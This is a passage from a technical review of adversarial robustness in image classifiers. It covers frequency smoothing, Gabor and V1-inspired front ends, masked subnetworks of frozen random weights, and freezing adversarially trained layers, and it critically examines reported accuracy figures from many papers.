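Another possible explanation concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while fine texture and pixel-by-pixel noise have high ones. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so if a perturbation relies on high frequencies, a filter that removes them can weaken the attack and leave most of the image intact.

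A filter with weights $(1/4, 1/2, 1/4)$ shows how this works along a single row of pixels. It leaves a constant brightness unchanged. A perturbation that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ disappears, because each pixel's change cancels against those of its neighbours. In general, a convolution multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, called its gain. For this filter, the gain at frequency $\omega$ is

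$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\omega,$$

which falls from 1 for constant brightness to 0 for the alternating pattern.

Random filters do not smooth in this way, because a large bank of them passes high frequencies as strongly as low ones. If the weights of a filter are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, its average squared gain is the same at every frequency, though an individual filter passes some frequencies better than others.

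Cazenavette and colleagues tested smoothing directly by blurring the frozen random filters of a ConvMixer before training. At 2/255, the largest perturbation in this experiment, blurring raised robust accuracy by more than a quarter of its previous value without reducing clean accuracy. The blurred and unblurred filters were both random and frozen, so the gain came from smoothing.

Smoothing does not explain why random filters were more robust than trained ones in the first place. The trained ConvMixer filters already favoured low and middle frequencies, so they should have been more robust if frequency were the explanation. Cazenavette and colleagues concluded that trained filters must be less robust for another reason, possibly because they pick up statistical shortcuts in the data. However, they compared the robustness of trained and random filters in ResNets but examined smoothness in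 ConvMixers, so their conclusion assumes that the two designs behave alike.

Even blurred filters don't keep high frequencies out of a ConvMixer, because a skip connection carries each layer's input around its spatial filters. A white-box attacker can also adapt, because the input gradient passes back through the same filters and so points towards perturbations that they let through. Smoothing helps to the extent that those perturbations do less damage within the same budget.

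Other researchers have obtained similar gains without freezing anything. Tomen (2021), in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*, multiplied trainable filters by a Hamming window, which reduces their weights towards the edges and limits unwanted responses at other frequencies. This made the networks more robust to several attacks. In a doctoral dissertation, Grabinski studied downsampling, the step in which a network shrinks its grids. If the network does not first remove the highest frequencies, they reappear in the smaller grid as false low ones, an effect called aliasing. Downsampling methods designed to prevent aliasing made networks more robust even without adversarial training.

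### Gabor layers

A Gabor filter is a pattern of parallel stripes that fades out from its centre. It responds to edges and textures at a particular angle and scale, much like some cells in the visual cortex of animals. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to the first three convolutional layers of several networks with filters of the form

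$$e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2)} \cos(\lambda x' + \psi),$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's angle. Only the angles are fixed. Training sets $\sigma$, which controls how quickly the pattern fades, along with its shape ($\gamma$), the spacing of the stripes ($\lambda$), their position ($\psi$) and a scale factor for each filter.

The attack used 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gabor filters raised the robust accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer network, from 23.63% to 30.11%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.03% to 91.35%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, VGG16 gained almost nine points of robust accuracy. A Wide ResNet also gained nine points on SVHN at 2/255, but nothing at 8/255, where both versions were about 1% accurate. On ImageNet at 8/255, VGG16 was slightly less accurate under attack with Gabor filters (2.24%)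 than without them (2.95%).

Some of these figures are probably too high. An ordinarily trained network usually scores close to zero at 8/255, so 23.63% suggests that the attack missed many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of ordinary AlexNet rose from 4.80% at 8/255 to 5.37% at 16/255, which cannot happen if the attack finds the worst perturbations. Part of the improvement from Gabor layers could therefore come from input gradients that are harder for the attack to use. A smaller gain remained under adversarial training, where Gabor layers and an added penalty took VGG16 from 41.95% to 44.02% on CIFAR-10.

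That penalty targets the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. Pérez and colleagues derive an upper bound on this constant for an unscaled Gabor filter, and the bound falls towards 1 as $\sigma$ grows. A large $\sigma$ also makes the pattern fade so quickly that only the central pixel matters. On MNIST, the penalty turned every filter into a single point. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 was 4.39% for the ordinary network, 7.94% with Gabor layers and 22.69% with both Gabor layers and the penalty.

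Pérez and colleagues attribute the gains from Gabor layers to smaller Lipschitz constants, which they measured in most of those layers. This is plausible, but later layers can amplify the signal again, so a small constant in the first few layers doesn't guarantee that the whole network is robust. Training sets the shapes of the Gabor filters, so frozen shapes can't explain any of the Gabor results. Smoothing can't explain the MNIST result either, because a single-point filter passes all frequencies equally.

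### A fixed model of the visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) describes VOneNet, whose first block uses frozen Gabor filters to imitate V1, the first area of the primate cortex to process images. The filters' angles, sizes and stripe spacings come from measurements of real neurons. Half of the block's 512 channels apply a ReLU, and the other half measure the strength of a striped pattern regardless of exactly where its stripes fall. The block then adds random noise to each output, with a variance that depends on the strength of the response, as in real neurons. The rest of the network is a standard classifier trained on ImageNet.

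The idea came from a comparison of 30 existing networks. Those whose hidden layers better predicted the responses of V1 neurons in macaques also tended to be more robust to very small perturbations, with a correlation of 0.85.

VOneNet did well against weak white-box attacks, where the largest $L_\infty$ budget was 1/255. With ResNet50 as the base network, average accuracy under $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks rose from 16.4% to 51.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet50 reached 52.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 62.4%, compared with 71.7% for VOneNet and 75.6% for the base network.

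Most of the gain depended on noise. When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise and retrained the network, its accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, to about 20.5%. The fixed filters and other noise-free parts of the block therefore added only about four points alone.

The filters and the noise also reinforced each other. Adding the same kind of noise to an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement across attacks and image corruptions such as blur. This interaction is not evidence for freezing in particular, because none of the comparisons included trainable Gabor filters. Training with noise also led the later, trained layers to rely on more robust features. When the researchers switched the noise off only during the attack, VOneNet kept more than half of its gain in robustness.

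Leaving out VOneNet's high-frequency Gabor filters lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.7, which is also evidence against the idea that its robustness comes simply from blocking high frequencies. Resemblance to the brain is not a sufficient explanation either, since VOneNet predicted V1 responses about equally well with and without noise but was much less robust without it.

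In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2022) put the same front end before a small convolutional network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. They also tried a scattering transform, which analyses an image with wavelets, fixed wave-like filters of several sizes and orientations. These filters are derived mathematically, without measurements of neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

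| Network | Noise | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed V1 front end | None | 64.42 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Fixed V1 front end | Neuron-like | 58.66 | 18.07 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| Fixed wavelets | None | 76.44 | 6.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fixed wavelets | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 46.12 | 26.16 | 24.84 | 39.88 |
| Adversarially trained network | None | 58.07 | 33.94 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

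Without noise, neither set of fixed filters gave any useful robustness. The wavelet network kept 6.03% accuracy against FGSM, a single-step attack, but almost none against PGD, so single-step attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. The favourable results for random filters came from tests with weak attacks, including FGSM.

With noise added, both fixed front ends scored much higher against AutoAttack than against PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the noise was probably disrupting its search. The PGD figures are therefore more reliable, and on those Su and Kempe found the best fixed front end less robust than adversarial training. The noise that improved its robustness also lowered the wavelet network's clean accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

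## Learning which frozen random weights to keep

In the networks with random filters, training could still set the weights that combined the filters. A more extreme method never adjusts the weights' random values, and training only selects which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found a subnetwork of random weights inside a Wide ResNet-50 that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy on ImageNet. Other researchers then ran the same kind of search on adversarial examples, and some of the subnetworks they found were about as robust as adversarially trained networks.

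### Scores and masks

The search algorithm, called edge-popup, gives each frozen weight $\theta_i$ a trainable score $s_i$.

1. Draw the weights and the scores at random, and freeze the weights.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores by setting $q_i = 1$, and remove the rest by setting $q_i = 0$. The numbers $q_i$ form the mask.
3. Run a batch of training images through the network with weights $q_i\theta_i$ and compute the loss.
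4. Change the scores by gradient descent and return to step 2.

The last step has a difficulty. A tiny change in a score almost never changes which weights rank highest, so the true derivative of $q_i$ with respect to $s_i$ is zero almost everywhere, and the scores would never move. The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating the derivative as 1 in the backward pass:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_i} = \theta_i\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (q_i\theta_i)}.$$

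Suppose a hidden unit has three incoming weights, $(1, -1, 1)$, with scores $(0.30, 0.22, 0.20)$, and the layer keeps the two with the highest scores. For the inputs $(0.5, 0.8, 0.4)$, the unit receives $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. If the loss falls by 1 for each increase of 1 in this sum, the score gradients are $(-0.5, 0.8, -0.4)$. A step with learning rate 0.1 changes the scores to $(0.35, 0.14, 0.24)$. The third weight now replaces the second, and the unit receives $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$. The weights have kept their values, but the sum has moved in the direction that lowers the loss.

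The search therefore fits the choice of weights to the training images, even though the weight values are random and frozen. This leaves training a great deal of freedom, because a network with 21 million weights has about $2^{1{,}700{,}000}$ different subnetworks that keep 1% of them.

The straight-through approximation affects only the scores. The mask is constant during an attack, so the approximation does not obfuscate the input gradient, and the attacker can compute it exactly.

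### Searching with adversarial examples

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, put the mask into the min-max problem of adversarial training in place of the weights:

$$\min_{q}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(q \odot \theta,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $q$ may contain only a fixed number of ones. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven steps of PGD against the current subnetwork and then updated the scores, for 160 passes through the training data. They called the results robust scratch tickets, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large random networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained alone to similar accuracy.

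Fu and colleagues' main test was a 20-step PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A ticket that kept 10% of a randomly initialised WideResNet32 reached 51.33% robust accuracy and 83.45% clean accuracy. An unpruned, adversarially trained ResNet18 reached 50.19% and 81.73%, although the ticket had 60% fewer weights. However, the ticket came from a larger architecture, and adversarially training the whole WideResNet32 gave higher scores of 52.27% and 85.93%.

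The ImageNet results have the same complication. A ticket that kept a quarter of the weights in a random ResNet101 was 40.65% accurate under attack at 2/255, compared with 37.09% for an adversarially trained ResNet18 of similar size, but the ticket was also much deeper. A ticket from a ResNet50 did worse than the ResNet18.

Fu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

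| Weights kept | ResNet18 | WideResNet32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.75 | 48.90 |
| 10% | 45.30 | 43.91 |
| 20% | 42.55 | 46.80 |
| 30% | 45.14 | 48.91 |
| 50% | 42.19 | 48.28 |
| 70% | 42.18 | 44.46 |
| All, adversarially trained | 46.39 | 49.66 |

Here the 10% ticket from WideResNet32 has robust accuracy 2.48 points below that of the adversarially trained ResNet18, which reverses the main result. The ticket's reported accuracy may be an error, because raising the perturbation budget to 12/255 lowered it by only 0.24 points, while the other WideResNet32 tickets lost between 3 and 6 points. The 5% ticket still beat the ResNet18 by 2.51 points. No ticket matched the adversarially trained version of its own architecture.

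Fu and colleagues report lower accuracy at both extremes of the keep ratio. A mask that keeps every weight leaves an untrained network, which guesses at random, and they expected tickets keeping more than 60% to be less accurate because they are too similar to that network. They expected tickets keeping 5% or less to have too few weights for the task. Under AutoAttack, neither effect is large within the range in the table. Removing 30% of the weights is enough to turn a random ResNet18 into a classifier with 42% robust accuracy, and the 5% ticket is the most robust of the ResNet18 tickets.

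The tickets also did well against attacks in the $L_2$ norm, which the search had not used. With an $L_2$ budget of 2, a 20% ticket from ResNet18 kept 42.51% accuracy, compared with 39.04% for the adversarially trained network. But the same ticket scored 42.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An $L_2$ budget of 2 permits every perturbation that 8/255 permits and many more, so the nearly equal scores suggest that the $L_2$ attack missed some adversarial examples.

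### Random values and trained values

The most robust tickets came from random weights that all had the same magnitude within a layer and differed only in sign. Gaussian and uniform weights gave less robust tickets at the same keep ratio. Fu and colleagues found no robust ticket when the mask had to remove whole channels instead of individual weights.

To test how much robustness freezing sacrificed, the researchers unfroze the weights remaining in the tickets and trained them adversarially. This changed robust accuracy by between −0.22 and +3.52 points for tickets keeping 1% to 20% of the weights, so frozen random values were nearly as good as trained ones once the mask suited them. When the researchers kept the mask but drew new random weights and trained those adversarially, robustness was similar to or lower than that of the untouched ticket at keep ratios of 5% to 20%, which indicates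 that the mask works best with the values it was chosen for.

Fu and colleagues then built a defence from several tickets. It keeps six masks for one random network and picks one at random for each prediction. An attacker who also picks a mask at random to prepare a perturbation will match the one used for the prediction only one time in six. Against 20-step PGD perturbations prepared this way, the ResNet18 version was 63.93% accurate. Accuracy fell to 57.59% when the attacker averaged the gradients of all six tickets. Under AutoAttack it was 51.92%, 5.53 points above the adversarially trained network. The same switching worked slightly better with masks over adversarially trained weights, so the gain does not depend on the weights being random.

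### Binary weights and later pruning methods

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, fixed every weight at $+1$ or $-1$. This loses little, because the normalisation after each convolution cancels the magnitude of the weights by rescaling the output. They added one more normalisation step before the class scores, because the scores would otherwise be so large that the loss gave useless gradients.

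Their other change concerned how many weights each layer keeps. Keeping 1% everywhere leaves just 17 weights in a first layer that has 1,728. Liu and colleagues instead chose the number kept in layer $i$, $k_i$, so that

$$\frac{k_1}{n_1^p} = \frac{k_2}{n_2^p} = \dots = \frac{k_L}{n_L^p},$$

where $n_i$ is the layer's original size. With $p = 1$, every layer keeps the same share. With $p = 0$, every layer keeps the same number. At $p = 0.1$, a layer 341 times as large as another is allotted only 1.8 times as many weights. In a 34-layer ResNet keeping 1% of its weights, changing $p$ from 1 to 0.1 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.57% to 44.88%.

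With a better choice of initial scores, accuracy reached 45.06% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The same architecture scored 43.26% when all its weights were adversarially trained, and Fu and colleagues' method scored 34.95% when it also kept only 1% of the weights. A small network with about as many weights as the mask kept reached 42.01% after adversarial training.

The advantage over full adversarial training is fragile. The full network reached 49.07% when trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. FlyingBird, which removes 99% of the weights while training the rest, reached 45.86%. Liu and colleagues also selected $p$ using results on the CIFAR-10 test set, which tends to favour their method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, their frozen network scored 33.04%, compared with 53.92% for the adversarially trained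 network.

Most work on adversarial pruning, which removes weights while trying to preserve robustness, starts from weights that adversarial training has already fitted. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness these methods share with the search over random weights. A slight change in the scores can swap many weights in or out of the mask, so the search can be unstable. At each step, the method shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original scores. This steers the search towards masks whose loss changes little when the scores change.

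For random weights, the benefit of the new search was small and inconsistent. Piras and colleagues reran Fu and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 and measured robustness with AutoAttack at 8/255. The new search raised robust accuracy from 34.42% to 34.92% for a ResNet18 that kept 10% of its weights, but lowered it from 32.66% to 31.09% for one that kept 1%. VGG16 with random weights barely learned the task, with clean accuracy between 18% and 30%.

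Trained weights did far better in the same experiments. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that learns a mask over adversarially trained weights. When Piras and colleagues used it to keep 10% of a ResNet18's weights, the network scored 47.41% before any further training of the weights, compared with 34.42% for random weights. Both mask searches lasted 20 passes through the data, but the trained weights had already had 100 passes of adversarial training. Fu and colleagues' original search over random weights lasted eight times as long and reached 45.30%, so much of the gap probably comes from the short search.

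### The effect of the adversarial search

These results show that a network can be robust even when none of its weight values were trained. But every robust mask came from a search that used adversarial examples, so the robustness may come from that search rather than from the random values. To find out, researchers would need to learn a mask over random weights from clean images alone and then attack the network.

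No one appears to have published this test. Liu and colleagues came close by learning masks on clean CIFAR-10 images. Their binary network kept 1% of the weights and was 93.99% accurate on clean test images, but they did not report its accuracy under attack.

An experiment by Sehwag and colleagues gives the best indirect evidence, although it used trained weights. They started with a VGG16 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy at 8/255. They then used an adversarial search to choose half of its weights to remove and did not retrain the rest, so any gain came from the choice of weights. The pruned network reached 43.5% accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG16. Sehwag and colleagues did not attack a mask chosen for clean accuracy, so the experiment does not measure the effect of removing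 half the weights without the adversarial search. Sparsity alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports that ordinary winning tickets, which are small subnetworks with trained weights, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

In one comparison, Fu and colleagues ran their adversarial search on random weights, weights trained on clean images and adversarially trained weights. At the same keep ratio, the adversarially trained weights gave the most robust subnetworks, followed by the random weights and then the clean-trained weights. This fits the idea that ordinary training makes hidden weights worse for robustness. They also found that random noise in the image disturbed the last convolutional features more in a clean-trained ResNet18 than in an adversarially trained one. But the comparison of subnetworks does not isolate the effect of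 clean training, because the random weights had equal magnitudes, which worked best in the group's other tests, while trained weights vary in magnitude.

A mask learned from clean images would probably be easy to attack. The score gradient is the ordinary weight gradient multiplied by the frozen value, so the search tends to keep weights that lower the loss on clean images, including weights that use the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described. Running AutoAttack on networks with masks like those Liu and colleagues learned from clean images would test this prediction.

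## Freezing layers that have already been trained

Fu and colleagues compared masked networks and found that those with adversarially trained weights were the most robust. A simpler way to use such weights is to freeze whole layers of an adversarially trained network and train only the layers after them. The frozen layers already have some robustness, and freezing is meant to stop further training from destroying it.

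### Moving robust features to a new task

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, used this recipe:

1. Train a network adversarially on a source dataset.
2. Freeze every layer except the output layer.
3. Replace the output layer and train the new one on clean images from the target dataset.

The recipe pays the high cost of adversarial training once, and each new task then needs only ordinary training of a single layer.

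A short calculation shows why robustness can carry over. Let $z(x)$ be the frozen features, and suppose that no permitted perturbation moves them by more than $\kappa$. If $w_k$ holds the output weights for class $k$, an attacker can reduce the correct class's lead over class $k$ by at most

$$\|w_y - w_k\|\,\kappa.$$

The prediction does not change if its lead over every other class is larger than this. Adversarial training tends to make $\kappa$ small on source images, but $\kappa$ may be larger on target images, and training the new output layer on clean data does not ensure that the leads are large enough.

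Shafahi and colleagues compared source models trained on clean images with adversarially trained ones. They attacked the models with 20-step PGD, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 5/255 when the source dataset was ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target dataset.

| Source and target | Clean-trained source: clean | Under attack | Robust source: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
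| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 83.05 | 0.00 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes to the other half | 71.44 | 0.00 | 58.48 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 49.66 | 0.00 | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.49 | 0.01 | 88.33 | 22.66 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 72.84 | 0.05 | 68.88 | 15.21 |

The adversarially trained and clean-trained source models were frozen in the same way, but the clean-trained ones had almost no robust accuracy. The robustness therefore came from the earlier adversarial training, though much of it was lost in transfer. At a perturbation size of 8/255, direct adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 45.84% robust accuracy, compared with 17.70% for features from CIFAR-100. At 5/255, it gave 53.11%, compared with 22.66% for features from ImageNet.

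Shafahi and colleagues report one case in which transfer nearly matched direct adversarial training. They trained a robust network on half of CIFAR-100's classes and fitted one output layer to those classes and another to the rest. The average robust accuracy was 20.51%, against 22.76% for a network trained adversarially on all 100 classes. But each output layer chose among only 50 classes, which is easier.

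Freezing robust features works best when target data are scarce. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, frozen robust features from ImageNet gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training, either from scratch or starting from the same ImageNet network. With more images, adversarially fine-tuning the ImageNet network produced a more robust model.

Adding five hidden layers before the new output layer seemed to make networks with clean-trained ImageNet features more robust, raising their accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD from 0.00% to 6.61%. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the cross-entropy loss had become flat, so they repeated the attack with a loss that compares class scores directly, and accuracy fell back to 0.00%. Networks built on robust features withstood this second attack as well.

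Reusing published layers also helps an attacker. According to *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, someone who has only the first layers of a network can make adversarial examples that still work after the developer has retrained the later layers on another dataset.

Freezing is not the only way to preserve the features. Shafahi and colleagues also let every layer train, with a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust source network:

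$$\min_{w,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w, \theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|z(x,\theta) - z(x,\theta^\star)\|\big],$$

where $\theta^\star$ holds the source network's weights. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.005$ gave 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy. Freezing had given almost the same robustness with 72.05% clean accuracy. With a negligible penalty, clean accuracy rose to 89.07% and robust accuracy dropped to 0.61%. What had to stay fixed was roughly the output of the layers, and the weights could move as long as that output did not change much.

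### Which layers carry the robustness

To find out which layers make an adversarially trained Wide ResNet robust, Shafahi and colleagues divided it into 17 blocks and retrained progressively more of them on clean images, starting from the output end and keeping the rest frozen. Robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the last blocks, but suddenly collapsed as they unfroze more.

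In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) split VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules and trained each network on either clean images or adversarial examples. They then froze all the modules before or after a chosen point, reset the others to random values and retrained those on the other kind of data. Under 200-step PGD on CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early modules had most recently been trained on adversarial examples, so adversarially retraining only the late modules did not make a clean-trained network robust. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy.

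The layers that mattered differed between the datasets. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the middle modules also mattered. They still concluded that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness.

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, did similar experiments on CIFAR-10 and reported the accuracy for every possible cut. Their ResNet has one initial convolution, four stages of convolutions and an output layer. The table gives robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255. Full adversarial training achieved 48.38%.

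| Cut after | Early part robust and frozen, rest retrained on clean images | Early part clean-trained and frozen, rest retrained adversarially | Late part robust and frozen, rest retrained on clean images | Late part clean-trained and frozen, rest retrained adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.00 | 47.59 | 13.44 | 0.51 |
| Stage 1 | 1.43 | 43.10 | 0.21 | 13.58 |
| Stage 2 | 12.47 | 17.45 | 0.00 | 29.83 |
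| Stage 3 | 29.34 | Did not learn | 0.05 | 45.81 |
| Stage 4 | 45.05 | Did not learn | 0.00 | 49.08 |

These figures support the early-layer account less than the paper's title suggests. A network whose first stage was trained on clean images and then frozen still reached 43.10% robust accuracy after the remaining layers were adversarially trained, so robust early layers are not strictly necessary. They are not sufficient either, since robust accuracy was 1.43% when the first stage was robust and the rest was retrained on clean images.

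The order of training also matters. In networks with clean-trained layers up to stage 1 and adversarially trained layers after it, robust accuracy was 43.10% when the early layers were trained and frozen first, and 0.21% when the later layers were. The layers trained last adapt to the frozen ones, so a layer's contribution depends on the layers around it.

The evidence that early layers matter for robustness is much stronger beyond the first stage. Bakiskan and colleagues froze the clean-trained weights in stage 4, which holds about three quarters of the network's weights, and in the output layer, and trained the earlier layers adversarially. The network reached 45.81% robust accuracy, close to full adversarial training. When they instead froze the clean-trained layers through stage 3 and trained the rest adversarially, the network never did better than random guessing. In a VGG network,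 freezing the first four convolutional layers was enough to cause the same failure.

They explain this by tracking the perturbation through the network. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the output of layer $\ell$, the perturbation-to-signal ratio is

$$\frac{\|h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x+\delta)\|}{\|h_\ell(x)\|}.$$

In a clean-trained network, this ratio grows as the signal passes through the layers. Adversarial training limits that growth, and the difference in ratio between the clean-trained and adversarially trained network increases fastest in the early layers. After enough clean-trained layers, the later layers receive inputs too distorted to learn from.

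Bakiskan and colleagues also cite the loss under attack as evidence. Making the layers through stage 1 robust cut this loss from 38.1 to 19.8, even though robust accuracy was still close to zero. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because halving all of a network's class scores would also roughly halve such a large loss without changing any prediction. They ran each experiment only once, but differences as large as those in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

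When Siddiqui and Breuel reset an early layer of a clean-trained ResNet-50 to random values and did not retrain it, robust accuracy tended to rise. They took this as a sign that training creates the vulnerability, but the reset may simply have damaged the network. A damaged network can look more robust than a working one, because an ordinary network scores about 0% under a strong attack, while one that always predicts the same class scores 10% on CIFAR-10. One VGG network in Bakiskan and colleagues' tables had 10.29% clean accuracy and kept 9.95% under attack.

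### Semirobust subnetworks

Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove when robust early layers are enough. Let $F_j(x)$ be the output of layer $j$, and let the labels be $y = \pm 1$. The first $j$ layers are semirobust, with constant $\gamma_j$, if some readout function $G_j$ from that layer to the labels satisfies

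$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, G_j(F_j(x+\delta))\right] \ge \gamma_j.$$

This is Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robustly useful feature, applied to a layer.

The theorem states that if the first $a$ layers are semirobust, the rest of the network is too, provided that every later layer depends strongly enough on the one before. Write $h_j$ for the output of layer $j$ on a perturbed input. The theorem has two assumptions:

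- Within each class, the mutual information between $h_{j-1}$ and $h_j$ must average at least $\rho_j$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
- For some constant $U_j$, the following must hold for every permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(h_{j-1}, h_j \mid y)}{p(h_{j-1}\mid y)\,p(h_j \mid y)}\right] \le U_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[y\,(G_j(h_j) - G_{j-1}(h_{j-1}))\big] \ge 1 + U_j.$$

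The last inequality assumes most of the conclusion, because it requires each layer's readout to agree with the correct label, under perturbation, better than the previous layer's readout did. The expectation on the left is at least 1, so $U_j$ is at least 1 and the agreement must rise by at least 2 at every layer. If the readouts return labels of $\pm 1$, agreement can only range from $-1$ to 1, so the previous layer would have to be wrong on every input. This contradicts its being semirobust with a positive constant. Unbounded scores avoid the contradiction, but then multiplying a readout by a large number can be enough to meet the condition.

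The experiments are more useful than the theorem. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, full adversarial training gave 39.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Craig and colleagues kept this network's early layers and reset the last 12 to clean-trained weights, which cut robust accuracy to 16.60%. They then froze the early layers and trained the last 12 adversarially, and robust accuracy rose to 40.13% after about eight passes through the data. On CIFAR-100, the same replacement cut robust accuracy from 17.38% to 1.16%, and about five passes of the same retraining restored it.

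The small improvements over the original networks mean little, because Craig and colleagues stopped training when test accuracy reached the baseline and reported the best of ten trials. But robust early layers did make adversarial training of the remaining layers very quick, although it was still necessary.

Mutual information also did not predict which networks were robust. Its values were often similar for the clean-trained and adversarially trained late layers, even though the clean-trained ones had much lower accuracy under attack. Craig and colleagues accept that mutual information may not capture the whole dependency.

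### Early layers and the final decision

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (Fort, 2024) reports results that seem opposite to the early-layer results. In ResNet152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, when perturbations changed the final prediction, the features in early and intermediate layers still largely matched the original class. Attacks on one intermediate layer had limited effect on classification from earlier or later layers.

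The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because Fort measured where the predicted class changes, while the freezing experiments measured where retraining can prevent that change. Suppose a perturbation starts at 3% of the signal and each layer increases that share by half. After two layers it is about 7%, which may be too little to change a class read off at that point. After eight layers it is 77%. The prediction changes in the late layers, even though the change would have been prevented if early layers had damped the perturbation.

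Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the features of clean and adversarial images using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In clean-trained networks, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. This need not conflict with Fort's result, since features can shift in directions that have little effect on the predicted class. t-SNE plots can also exaggerate small separations.

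Fort's title should not be taken to mean that the final layer causes the problem. Shafahi and colleagues put new output layers on clean-trained features and measured robust accuracies of about zero. Bakiskan and colleagues trained only the output layer adversarially, again on clean-trained features, and the network failed to learn. This training should have worked if the information needed for a robust decision were easy to read from the last hidden layer.

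An intermediate layer may withstand a standard attack only because the attack did not target it. *LAFEAT* describes an attack that uses a network's intermediate features to find better perturbations, and reports that these features are vulnerable even in robust models. The same weakness affected the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from intermediate layers and applies random transformations to the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) reports that attacks adapted to the defence cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. It would therefore be a mistake to freeze the intermediate layers of an ordinary network because they withstood a standard attack.

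### Freezing during adversarial training

In the methods above, the frozen layers finished training before the rest began. Freezing can also be part of adversarial training itself, mainly to prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues even though accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) reports an example in a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under 20-step PGD peaked at 52.32% and fell to 44.44% by the end of 200 passes through the data, when its robust accuracy on training images had reached about 92%.

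A developer can limit the damage from robust overfitting by early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network saved when its robust accuracy peaked. A remedy for robust overfitting should therefore achieve higher robust accuracy than that version as well as the final one.

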